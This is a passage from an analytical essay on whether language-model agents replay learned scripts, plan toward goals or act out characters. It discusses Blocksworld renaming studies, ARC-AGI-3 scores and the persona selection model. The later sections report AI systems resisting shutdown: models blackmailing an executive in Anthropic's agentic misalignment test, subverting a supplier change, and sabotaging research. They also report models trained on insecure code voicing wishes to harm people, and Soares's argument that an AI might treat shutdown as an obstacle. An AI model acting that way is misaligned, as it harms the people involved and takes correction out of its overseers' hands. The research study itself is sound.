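The main argument for the replay view comes from a puzzle called Blocksworld. As *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes it, an agent must rearrange stacks of lettered blocks using four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. It can hold only one block at a time and cannot take a block that has another on top.

Suppose there are three blocks. C sits on A, and B is beside them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. After moving C off A, the agent has to put B on C before it puts A on B. Putting A on B first would achieve half of the goal, but the agent would have to take A off again before it could move B onto C. The agent therefore has to choose each step with the later ones in mind.

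Researchers can rename everything in this puzzle without changing its logic, so the same six steps still solve it. In a version called Mystery Blocksworld, one block "craves" another instead of being on it. A block with nothing on top has "province", and a block on the table has "planet". An empty hand is "harmony", and holding a block is "pain". The puzzle now begins with C craving A, and the goal is for A to crave B and B to crave C.

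| Step | Ordinary version | Renamed version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

The model receives the complete rules in both versions. In the renamed version, for example, overcoming B from C requires "pain B" and "province C". A conventional planning program does equally well on either version because it never uses the everyday meanings of the words. A model that has learned how people usually talk about stacking blocks can't use that knowledge in the renamed version. According to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), such puzzles test whether models use common-sense knowledge and how much worse they do without it.

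Early results strongly favoured the replay view. Kambhampati and colleagues collected scores on small puzzles with at most five blocks. GPT-4, a 2023 model, solved about a third of the ordinary puzzles and hardly any of the renamed ones. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, released in September 2024, solved nearly all of the ordinary puzzles but only about half of the renamed ones.

### Is the renamed puzzle just harder to read?

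A drop after renaming could occur because the new names make the puzzle harder to read, so it does not necessarily mean that the model was retrieving a script. To use the rule for "overcome", a solver has to remember what "pain" and "province" stand for, and a solver who mixes them up will fail however well they plan. People have similar trouble with abstract problems, and few would conclude that those who fail cannot reason. In the psychologist Peter Wason's card puzzle, most people fail to test a rule about letters and numbers correctly, but many more succeed when a rule of the same form is about age and alcohol.

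Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave 40 Blocksworld puzzles to Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, and replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the names with meaningless ones. The model solved 27 puzzles with the original names, and 25, 19, 15 and 16 as more names were replaced. It never refused to answer. The additional failures came from badly formed actions and actions that the rules did not allow at that point.

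The length of the shortest solution stayed the same throughout, so unfamiliar vocabulary must have caused the drop, but the result doesn't show how. Each new name makes the rules harder to follow and also makes the puzzle less like anything in the training text, so a gradual decline fits both explanations. Qwen solved 16 puzzles without any familiar names, which rules out the strongest claim, that the model depended on them entirely.

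Models that can reason through the text at length offer a better way to separate the explanations. If models fail because they lose track of the names, the extra reasoning should recover most of the lost performance. If they fail because they have nothing suitable to retrieve, it should help much less.

### The scores of 2025 and 2026

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested this on much harder puzzles. The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld, box-pushing puzzles and elevator control. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. In the renamed version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, properties and objects. The researchers also ran conventional planning programs for comparison,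 including Scorpion Maidu, which had won a track of the 2023 planning competition.

| Solver | All tasks solved (of 360), ordinary | All tasks solved, renamed | Blocksworld solved (of 45), ordinary | Blocksworld solved, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
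| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

GPT-4.1 still fits the old pattern: it solved none of the tasks once the names were replaced. DeepSeek-R1 lost about two fifths of its score and GPT-5 about a quarter. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than 6%, and on the renamed tasks it came within three tasks of the planning program's score. It also wrote considerably more reasoning on the renamed tasks, as we would expect from the reading explanation.

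A defender of the replay view could argue that Gemini used the extra working to recognise the puzzle and retrieve what it knew about it. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, but it never identified the other four. If recognition explained its performance, its score should have dropped less in the domains it recognised, but it lost seven tasks in total in each group. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that recalling known domains cannot fully explain the model's ability. Kambhampati's own warnings about written reasoning make it hard to rule out that Gemini recognised the other domains without writing it down, but a defender would need separate evidence that it did.

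The renaming argument was therefore a strong reason to think that the models of 2023 needed familiar words to plan, but it no longer applies to the best models. Familiar words still help, since every model's total fell without them.

A more modest version of the view, that models have learned general methods instead of particular sequences, is still consistent with the evidence. Gemini often solved Blocksworld by taking every stack apart, putting all the blocks on the table and building the goal from there. This well-known method works for any arrangement of blocks. Its steps and their number depend on the blocks, so it isn't a script in the sense used so far. An agent that uses it still has to work out which block to move next, and the longest plans the models found had hundreds of steps. But applying a known method correctly, even for hundreds of steps, is less of an achievement than finding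 a method for a problem that nobody has taught the agent to solve.

Smaller models show a similar limit. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 planning questions to 11 open models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The pattern of right and wrong answers pointed to two separate abilities. The first, judging whether an action is possible and what it will change, improved with model size and longer reasoning. The second, judging which situations can be reached at all and what must happen on the way to them, hardly improved, even when a harness gave the models files to record the options they had already tried. A model with only the first ability can check the next step of a familiar sequence but will struggle to plan a new one.

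Yet the models may contain some of the missing knowledge but not use it. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements.

### What the view predicts for new situations

The replay view can be tested only if its defenders say in advance how much an agent may adjust a script. Otherwise, any successful solution could count as a retrieved sequence with enough adjustments, and no experiment could refute the view. A reasonable limit would allow the agent to swap names and details, drop a step, or take a branch it has learned for the same kind of task, but not to combine familiar actions in an order that nothing in its training or prompt suggests.

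The view that agents replay learned scripts can be tested by changing tasks that an agent completes reliably so that the usual sequence of actions fails. The new solution should be as long as the old one, involve equally difficult reading, and use only actions the agent can already perform. If the view is right, success should depend on how closely the new solution resembles a sequence the agent has learned, and should fall almost to zero where nothing similar exists. If success stays near its original level in such cases, the view is wrong about that agent. Researchers outside the companies that build models seldom know what a model was trained on, so the test works best in environments invented for it.

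The view also implies that further training should help only with situations similar to those in the training. An agent trained to deal with closed rooms should get better at closed rooms, and perhaps at broken projectors if the remedy is similar, but not at handling a calendar that behaves in some unrelated new way. An agent that had learned to work from its goal would improve more broadly. Longer reasoning should help only when it leads the agent to a familiar case, so Gemini's results in the domains it did not identify already count against the view. Agents should also show the failures that script theory predicts.

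Ana's assistant could be tested with a calendar that blocks new events but still lets users copy and edit old ones. Suppose the assistant has copied and edited events before, but never to book a meeting, and the error message doesn't suggest doing so. If the view is right, the assistant will send the same request again, give up, or report a booking that doesn't exist. It is not replaying a script if it copies an old event, changes the guests, time and room, and then handles many equally unfamiliar problems in the same way.

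## The view that agents plan toward goals

An assistant that books Ana's meeting by copying an old event has found a method that its training did not teach it. On the view that agents plan toward goals, any agent that reliably finishes long, difficult jobs should be able to do this, because no collection of learned sequences could be large enough to cover such jobs. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made a well-known argument for this in 2023. Language models were then poor at long tasks and showed little sign of wanting anything. Some people took this apparent lack of wants as evidence against earlier warnings about AI systems that pursue goals. Soares replied that lacking wants and being poor at long tasks were more or less the same fact.

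### Soares's argument

The argument has four steps.

1. A long task, such as a large engineering project, takes place in a world too big and surprising to foresee. Things will go wrong that nobody listed in advance.
2. No finished plan can cover them all. A complete plan for a series of experiments would need a branch for every possible result, then further branches for whatever followed, and would soon be too large to write down.
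3. A system that reliably finishes such tasks must therefore notice obstacles as they arise, find ways around them and turn back toward the same outcome. If each obstacle sent it off toward a different outcome, it would seldom reach the one it started with.
4. A system that brings about one outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles wants that outcome, in a purely behavioural sense.

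The last step is a definition and makes no claim about feelings. Soares illustrates it with a blender. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one ejected the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals. This sense of "goal" is close to the definition used so far.

The second step is the strongest part of the argument against scripts. SAM could handle only obstacles much like those its programmers had foreseen, and obstacles can also occur together.

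The first step is weaker, because a long task may hold no surprises. An agent could spend all day processing a thousand invoices by repeating one script. Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans for Blocksworld ran to hundreds of steps, but nothing unexpected happened, such as a block breaking. The argument therefore applies to tasks with unforeseen obstacles, whatever their length. It also depends on how reliable the agent is. An agent can succeed nine times in ten without overcoming every obstacle, as long as the ones it can't handle spoil no more than a tenth of its attempts. If booked rooms cause most of the trouble in Ana's office, an agent with a script for booked rooms could reach that rate without planning.

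Soares accepts that wanting comes in degrees. It is also limited to the obstacles that a system can detect and act on. A good chess program steers toward checkmate from almost any position, whatever its opponent does, so in Soares's sense it wants to win. But it does nothing if somebody tips over the board, because it represents only the game.

### From steering to a goal of its own

Soares also claimed, with what he admitted was even less argument, that a system may pursue a different outcome from the one its developers trained it for. Evolution favoured humans who passed on their genes, but humans came to want good meals, warm nights and friends, and they later invented birth control. If an AI system's goals differed from its developers' intentions, their attempt to shut it down would be another obstacle for it to get around.

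Besides steering, this conclusion requires a goal that stays the same from one task to the next and that the user cannot simply replace. One critic in the discussion of Soares's argument pointed out that a system could be very good at finding the action most likely to bring about X without wanting X, and would apply the same skill to Y if asked. Handling surprises doesn't require a lasting goal either, since someone can ask after each step which action would now be best. The critic thought the argument used "want" in two senses. In the first, a system wants something if it responds to a request with strategies that adapt to obstacles, so the user can change what it wants by changing the request. The warnings about AI rely on the second, in which people can neither control nor test what the system wants.

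Defenders of the argument had two answers. The first was to consider the whole system instead of the model alone. The loop that runs Ana's assistant calls the model again after each step, with her request still in the prompt. Even if the model has no goal of its own, the model and harness together steer toward the meeting, and developers have reason to keep making such systems better at removing obstacles. The second answer was that a system must want something to solve hard problems, because it must at least steer its own reasoning toward a good answer.

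Both answers seem right, but neither supplies the missing step. If Ana's assistant pursues the meeting because her request is in the prompt, replacing the request replaces the goal. An assistant can want to find a good answer in every conversation without wanting the same thing in all of them. Another participant compared many human aims to a business that makes apple pies while they are profitable and closes without resistance when they no longer are. Similarly, an agent can work competently toward a goal for a long time and then stop pursuing it.

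So the argument supports a modest version of the planning view, in which an agent chooses its steps because they lead to the outcome its instructions set. Finding Ana another room is not evidence for the strong version, in which the agent has a stable goal of its own. That would require evidence that the agent pursues the same outcome when its instructions ask for something else, or that it works to prevent people from changing its aim.

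### What examples and rewards teach

Soares's argument concerns what a successful agent must be like and doesn't address how training would produce one. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies that question with a mathematical model simple enough for exact proofs. The paper represents planning as finding a path through a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way connections. In Blocksworld, for instance, each arrangement of the blocks would be a node and each legal move would be a connection. The language model receives a start node and a target node, then writes the nodes of a path between them.

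In a hypothetical graph with five nodes, A leads to B and C, both of which lead to D, and D leads to E. A model first learns from nine examples that go from A to D through B, one that goes from A to D through C, and several that go from D to E.

Wang and colleagues assume that the model chooses its next node using only the target and the node it has reached, which is roughly how their trained models behaved. They prove that learning from examples then leads to these probabilities:

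P(next node *k*, given target *i* and current node *j*) = N(*i*, *j*, *k*) / N(*i*, *j*)

Here N(*i*, *j*, *k*) is the number of times the examples with target *i* move from *j* to *k*, and N(*i*, *j*) is the number of times they move from *j* to any node. In the five-node graph, a model at A with target D chooses B 90% of the time and C 10% of the time. The examples with target E contain no move from A, so a model at A with that target could write anything. The examples show how to get from A to D and from D to E, but this kind of learning doesn't combine the two paths. The model has learned which nodes occur together, much as the replay view predicts.

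The model next practises going from A to E, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 for anything else. Its first attempts are guesses. Jumping straight from A to E gets 0 because the two aren't directly connected. Eventually it writes A, B, D, E and gets the reward. Wang and colleagues prove that, in its basic form, this training is equivalent to learning from the model's own successful attempts as examples. The advantage comes from exploration, which adds paths that the original examples lacked. The new path also teaches the model to continue from B to D when heading for E, so it can now get from B to E without having practised that task.

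The same training can reduce the variety of paths the model takes. The paths through B and C earn equal rewards, but by chance one will turn up more often than expected in a batch of attempts, and training then makes it more likely. Once a path has become rare, the model hardly ever tries it, so training has little chance to make it common again. According to the proof, the model's choices tend to become less varied even after it stops making mistakes. In the experiments, the model ended up with a single path for each pair of start and target, and its accuracy on pairs it had not practised declined as training went on.

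If B stands for the Cedar room and C for another room, this training produces an agent that always books Cedar, although it had once learned an alternative. This example goes slightly beyond the result, because Wang and colleagues tested new pairs of nodes but never removed a connection. Their experiments also used very small models, mostly on a graph of 100 nodes.

The narrowing is not inevitable. Penalising the model for departing too far from its earlier behaviour preserved more paths but somewhat reduced accuracy on the training pairs. The researchers also tried Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each possible step will eventually bring and is common in game-playing programs but rare in language models. When training rewarded reaching the target and penalised every move along a connection that did not exist, the model learned to favour all the nodes that led onward to the target,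 and so kept both paths. When training rewarded only complete, valid paths, Q-learning failed almost entirely.

These results support part of the planning view. Reward training can teach real routes, and the model's steps then depend on its target. But even the best model here does not look ahead. It has learned a suitable next step for each combination of target and position, and it would keep choosing B after the connection from B to D disappeared. An agent with tools has an advantage because an error message enters its prompt and can affect its next choice.

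### What an agent must know to reach many goals

An agent that can reach a wide range of goals in an environment seems to need some knowledge of how that environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *General agents contain world models*, where a world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which one it is in, and that every state is reachable from every other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and that the probabilities of an action's outcomes in a given state never change. A goal is a series of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between such series, and its depth *n* is the number of subgoals. The agent must be competent at all goals up to depth *n*, meaning that its chance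 of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, for example, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal that an ideal agent would achieve 80% of the time.

Anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can then calculate the probability *P* of each result of each action. The error is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

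If a result occurs half the time and an agent has δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when the agent can handle goals of depth 11, and at most 0.07 when it can handle goals of depth 101. Longer goals therefore require more accurate knowledge.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and see which one it pursues. For example, an agent might have ten presses of a button that works 70% of the time, and choose whether to aim for at least *k* successes or fewer than *k*. A competent agent should choose "at least *k*" when *k* is seven, but "fewer than *k*" when *k* is eight. The value of *k* at which its choice switches shows roughly how often it expects the button to work.

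Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only the immediate outcome of their next action. Such an agent can perform its task perfectly even though no one can infer the probabilities from its choices. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states, the researchers recovered fairly accurate world models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

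The theorem constrains the replay view without refuting it. An agent might meet the requirement by having a suitable script for every goal, but together those scripts would contain all the information in a world model. A defender of replay must therefore accept that a very general agent knows more than sequences of steps, but can still argue that the agent doesn't use this knowledge to plan. Richens and colleagues accept that possibility, since they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model. Experiments are needed to determine whether any language model agent is general enough for the theorem to apply.

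Because the theorem assumes that the probabilities never change, it also leaves out the situations of most interest here. It covers new goals in a familiar environment, but a closed room or a renamed calendar field changes the environment. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge, including what causes what. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that are competent at a smaller range of goals.

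### Games without stated rules or aims

An agent has no stored world model to rely on in an environment it has never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that develops tests of general intelligence, presents 135 small games built to test agents in such environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo command and a click on a cell. The model learns from the system prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but it has to discover through its actions what the controls do and what counts as winning.

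The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and anything that resembled existing games. Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basic interaction, while later levels combine what the player has learned. Ten members of the public tried every game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

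The score rewards efficient play. Each level's score is the number of actions a typical successful person needed, divided by the number the agent needed, and then squared. If the person took 10 actions, an agent that took 20 scores 25%, and one that took 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The squaring penalises trial and error heavily, so a low score can mean that an agent solved some levels slowly.

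At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the games reserved for testing commercial models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%. Gemini nearly matched a leading planning program on puzzles with renamed parts, but those puzzles came with complete rules and a stated goal. Its ability to plan with known rules evidently did not enable it to discover rules efficiently.

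By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%. Part of the remaining difficulty came from the official harness, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes how OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off, without changing the model.

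The foundation has since reported scores from two setups. The standard setup is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the developer's own features for preserving hidden reasoning and condensing long conversations. The first row of the table below comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the other figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

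| Model | Released (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the adapted figure for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the setup, but the figure is too high to be the standard score. The best standard score rose from 0.5% to 81% in about eight months, and the adapted setup cannot explain that rise. The gap between the standard and adapted scores shows how much pursuing a goal depends on memory. An agent that forgets what it has learned has to discover it again, and every repeated action lowers its score.

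ARC Prize also found that in the adapted setup, at its highest level of reasoning, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. On average it used about half as many. It would be hard to play this efficiently by trying familiar sequences of actions until one worked. In the standard setup, the model kept notes on the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the steps it intended to take, in a shorthand it had devised for the game.

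In a separate test with a harness that let it run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze. When it met guards, it added rules for combat, and later a model of how the patrols moved. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. These programs ran, and the agent could use their results to choose its moves, so they are plans in the sense used here. Written reasoning, by contrast, can imitate planning, as Kambhampati and colleagues warned. The programs are not evidence for the strong version of the view, however, because the instruction to win came from the prompt.

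### Could practice on similar games explain the rise?

The foundation itself gives a reason to be suspicious of the scores. Its earlier tests used static puzzles, and *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers could generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train it on the solutions that a checker accepted. Whether or not anyone did this deliberately, the puzzles seem to have entered the training data. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. Developers could do the same with interactive games, and we cannot tell from the scores alone how much of this they did.

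The design makes simple memorisation unlikely. Developers can see 25 of the games, but the official scores come from other games, which are harder and have mostly different mechanics. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than about half as long as two separate programs. Experience with the visible games also seems to transfer poorly. An entrant in the foundation's public competition told ARC Prize (2026) that results on those games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

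Models that scored badly already had some of the ability. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used existing Claude models without further training. Their harness made the models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This raised the score on the easier, public games to about 99%. But people supplied the method, so the result shows that the models could carry it out, not that they would have thought of it.

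*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in the 2026 competition that comes closer to a controlled case. The agent, built on an open model, tests hypotheses with short series of actions and records in files what it has confirmed or ruled out. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, and its developers did not train it on the test games. But one of the selected entries switched to weights from reinforcement learning after six hours, so this case does not rule out practice on similar tasks either.

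Practice probably explains some of the rise. It could have taught agents to try each control, note what changes, guess the rule, test the guess and plan with it, but it could not have taught them the winning moves for a game with new mechanics. An agent that has learned this method follows a familiar routine only in the most general sense and still has to work out nearly all the details for each new game, which is much closer to planning than to replaying memorized moves.

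It is less clear whether the agent would use the method elsewhere. A player of these games knows from the start that it doesn't know the rules, while Ana's assistant faces a calendar that looks familiar and gives it no reason to experiment. ARC Prize also notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the world. The scores are strong evidence that the best agents can plan in a new situation when they recognise it as new, but much weaker evidence that an agent will notice when a familiar situation has changed.

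### What the view predicts for new situations

If an agent plans toward a goal, its success after a change should depend on whether it can find out what changed, whether its tools and abilities allow a solution, and whether it has enough time and memory to work one out. It should depend much less on how closely the solution resembles a sequence of steps the agent learned in training. For example, if a calendar blocks new events but allows copying existing ones, an assistant should discover that it can copy an event instead, even if its training never paired that fix with that error.

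If an agent plans toward goals, its mistakes should follow from its beliefs. If the assistant books the Cedar room because it has not been told that the room has closed, adding one sentence about the closure to the prompt should change its choice. If Ana changes only the goal, the assistant's steps should change at once.

A planner may still try the usual route first if training narrowed its habits, but it should look for another when that route fails. The modest version of the view is wrong about an agent that regularly repeats a failed step even though it knows why the step failed, has the actions it needs and can describe an alternative when asked.

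The view also predicts failures that a script follower would be less likely to produce. An agent that searches for any way to make the meeting happen may find one that Ana would have forbidden, such as cancelling a colleague's booking to free a room. Better planning makes such methods easier to find, and only the agent's other goals, its instructions or the limits of its tools would keep it from using them. If Ana told the assistant to forget the meeting, it would stop according to the modest version of the view, but on the strong version it might treat her message as another obstacle.

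## The view that agents act out a character who has goals

A third view holds that a language model agent does roughly what a character in a story would do. If Ana told her assistant to forget the meeting, a conscientious secretary in a novel would drop it, while a scheming computer in a thriller might not. Pretraining gives the model some grasp of people's goals, and post-training then teaches it to act out one character, a helpful assistant. On this view, the agent really does pursue goals, but they are the character's goals, and the script is the story the character seems to be in.

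The character can still plan, as far as the model's abilities allow. This view differs from the planning view mostly on where the goals come from and what would change them.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues gave the best-known statement of this view. In their account, a persona is a character with traits and aims that a model has learned from text and can act out. Pretraining gives the model a range of personas, some more probable than others. Post-training then serves as evidence about one of them, "the Assistant", who answers the user. Each training example makes characters who would have given that answer more probable and the rest less probable. Post-training still leaves a range of possible characters, which the prompt can narrow further.

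As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model initially assigns a 90% probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer, 9% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. It then trains on an answer containing a security hole that the user did not ask for. The careful programmer would write such an answer once in 1,000 times, the careless one once in 20 and the malicious one half the time. By Bayes's rule, the probabilities become 9%, 43% and 48%. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have been about equally likely to write it, so the probabilities would hardly have changed.

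Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which training a model in one narrow habit also gave it other traits of the kind of person who would have that habit. Models trained on insecure code occasionally said in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm people. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Another model, trained to use archaic bird names, claimed that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the 19th century.

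Evidence from inside the models also supports this view. Researchers have found a pattern of internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters and places it near helpful human professionals, and this pattern exists before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that personas emerge early in the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model and stay stable. According to *Whether, Not Which* (2026), models represent emotions as clearly before post-training as after it.

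These results make it likely that the Assistant consists largely of material from pretraining, but a small share of the features in post-trained models, under 1% in one study, appear only after post-training. Marks and colleagues also warn that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would overestimate their share.

### Does anything besides the character have goals?

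The persona selection model leaves open whether the language model has goals of its own, apart from the character's. At one extreme, the language model has no goals and runs the character as an operating system runs a program. At the other, it resembles a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant character as a mask and could take it off to pursue its own goals.

An intermediate possibility is that training builds a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could play Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system as a whole deceives the user although neither character lies. Marks and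 colleagues also consider the possibility that a plot drives the character's behavior, as when a helpful assistant in a novel gradually becomes corrupt without intending to.

In one experiment, a user's message says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the model gets. Heads means working out a probability with dice, and tails means planning how to poison a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model continues it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the experiment, the model Anthropic had trained it from gave each result about half the time.

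The Assistant's preferences affected words that belonged to the user, so the post-trained model is not a neutral simulator. But the experiment does not show what has those preferences. The model itself might have them, the Assistant's traits might affect everything the model writes, or the model might have learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. Outside conversations, post-trained models mostly continue text as pretrained ones do, which is evidence against the shoggoth. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a code file and wrote the rest of the file.

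### The clue in the inbox

The difference between the three views is clearest in a test scenario from Anthropic's 2025 *agentic misalignment* experiments. A model plays Alex, an agent that oversees a company's email and is told to serve American interests. Alex learns from the emails that the company is changing direction and that Kyle, an executive, will shut Alex down at five o'clock and replace it with a system that has different goals. Another email reveals that Kyle is having an affair. The researchers ruled out other ways to stop the shutdown. For instance, colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind, and nobody who could overrule him can be reached.

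If Alex follows a script for handling office email, it sorts the messages, forwards some of them and lets the shutdown go ahead. If it plans toward its goal of keeping American interests represented, it uses the affair, because no honest methods are left. On the character view, it does what an AI called Alex would do in a story like this, and an author who mentions a secret and a deadline usually intends to use them. Willison, a programmer who wrote about the experiments, highlighted that Anthropic itself called this weakness in the design "Chekhov's gun", after the playwright's rule that a gun on the wall in the first act should go off later.

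Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of attempts, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. No model misbehaved when the agent faced no threat and no conflict over goals. The high rates are evidence that the models weren't following an office script, though a defender of the replay view could answer that they were following the script of a thriller. The rates don't help us choose between the planning view and the character view, because we would expect blackmail under either.

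To separate those two, an experimenter has to change something that matters to the story but not to the goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing only the agent's name in a related test, where the agent can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when it was called Claude, but far more often under randomly chosen names. A planner with the same goal and the same options would have no reason to act differently under another name.

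Kutasov and colleagues attribute the result to a gap in Claude's safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar setting with tools, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on the behavior that its pretraining text made likely for an AI in such a story.

Another finding is harder to interpret. Anthropic observed that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real than when it stated that it was a test. If the model had knowingly been writing fiction, we might have expected the reverse. Defenders of the character view can answer that characters believe their own stories are real, but they could have given that answer whatever the result.

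The other finding comes from a critic who rewrote the scenario to resemble an ordinary change of software supplier. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in only one of 30 attempts, but it tried to subvert the change in about half. Its instructions were to consider what its situation implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". When the critic removed that passage from one version, the model showed no signs of self-preservation in ten attempts. The passage may have given the model a goal to protect, or it may have suggested a story about a machine that protects its goals. The original scenario still produced blackmail without the passage.

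### How much the story matters

Stories also affect ordinary choices, not just those in unusual situations like the blackmail scenario. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three text games with the same stages, the same limits and the same four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to people, running tests and moving around. The player investigates a disease in one game, a computer fault in another and a jewel theft in the third. The researchers also gave each agent one of ten personalities, such as "methodical" or "sociable".

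Agents talked most in the medical game, read most in the computer game and tested most in the theft game. The story explained between 5 and 31 times as much of the variation in these actions as the assigned personality did. These habits often did not help. More reading correlated with more success in the computer game, but in the other two games the favoured action correlated with less success in two of the three models.

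The habits did not weaken when the researchers replaced the names of the actions with meaningless codes. The researchers also correctly predicted that a fourth game, set in a kitchen, would lead to more talking than the average of the first three.

Agents that chose each action for its usefulness should not have behaved this way, although the models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS) are now old. It is less clear whether the result favours characters or scripts, because an agent that looks for forensic evidence could be playing a detective or following a routine. The weak effect of the assigned personalities is only weak evidence against the character view, because a paragraph in a prompt influences a model much less than post-training does.

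*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides better evidence that characters matter separately from routines. The researchers trained models on short stories about people and then tested them in ordinary conversations. In some stories, a helpful adviser starts talking about bees when somebody says "don't". In others, a dismissive adviser responds to the same word by talking about crows. When a user said "don't" to the trained model, it brought up bees in about half of the conversations and crows in about a tenth. Instructing the model to be dismissive reversed the preference. When the researchers swapped the animals between the characters, the model still favored the helpful adviser's animal, so it was picking up habits from the character it resembled.

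Even unspoken attitudes carried over to the model. In one set of stories, a character's body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets, though the character never said so and gave good advice about them. When the model then had to choose between helping with a spreadsheet and comforting someone, it picked the spreadsheet 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories. A stored sequence of actions cannot explain this, because nobody in the stories turned down a spreadsheet.

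*Story Imprinting* nevertheless complicates the persona selection model. The stories were about other people and gave no direct evidence about the Assistant, and talking about bees when somebody says "don't" is not a habit of any familiar character. The researchers suggest that a model carries behaviour from one situation to another when its internal states in the two are similar. On this account, the Assistant is more like a collection of habits from characters who resemble it than a ready-made character that training selects.

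### The same origin as a reason for worry

LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* begins with the same account of training but draws a darker conclusion. LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI designs, distinguishes explicit agency, which developers build on purpose, such as with a loop that prompts a model to keep acting until the task is done, from implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that nobody designed.

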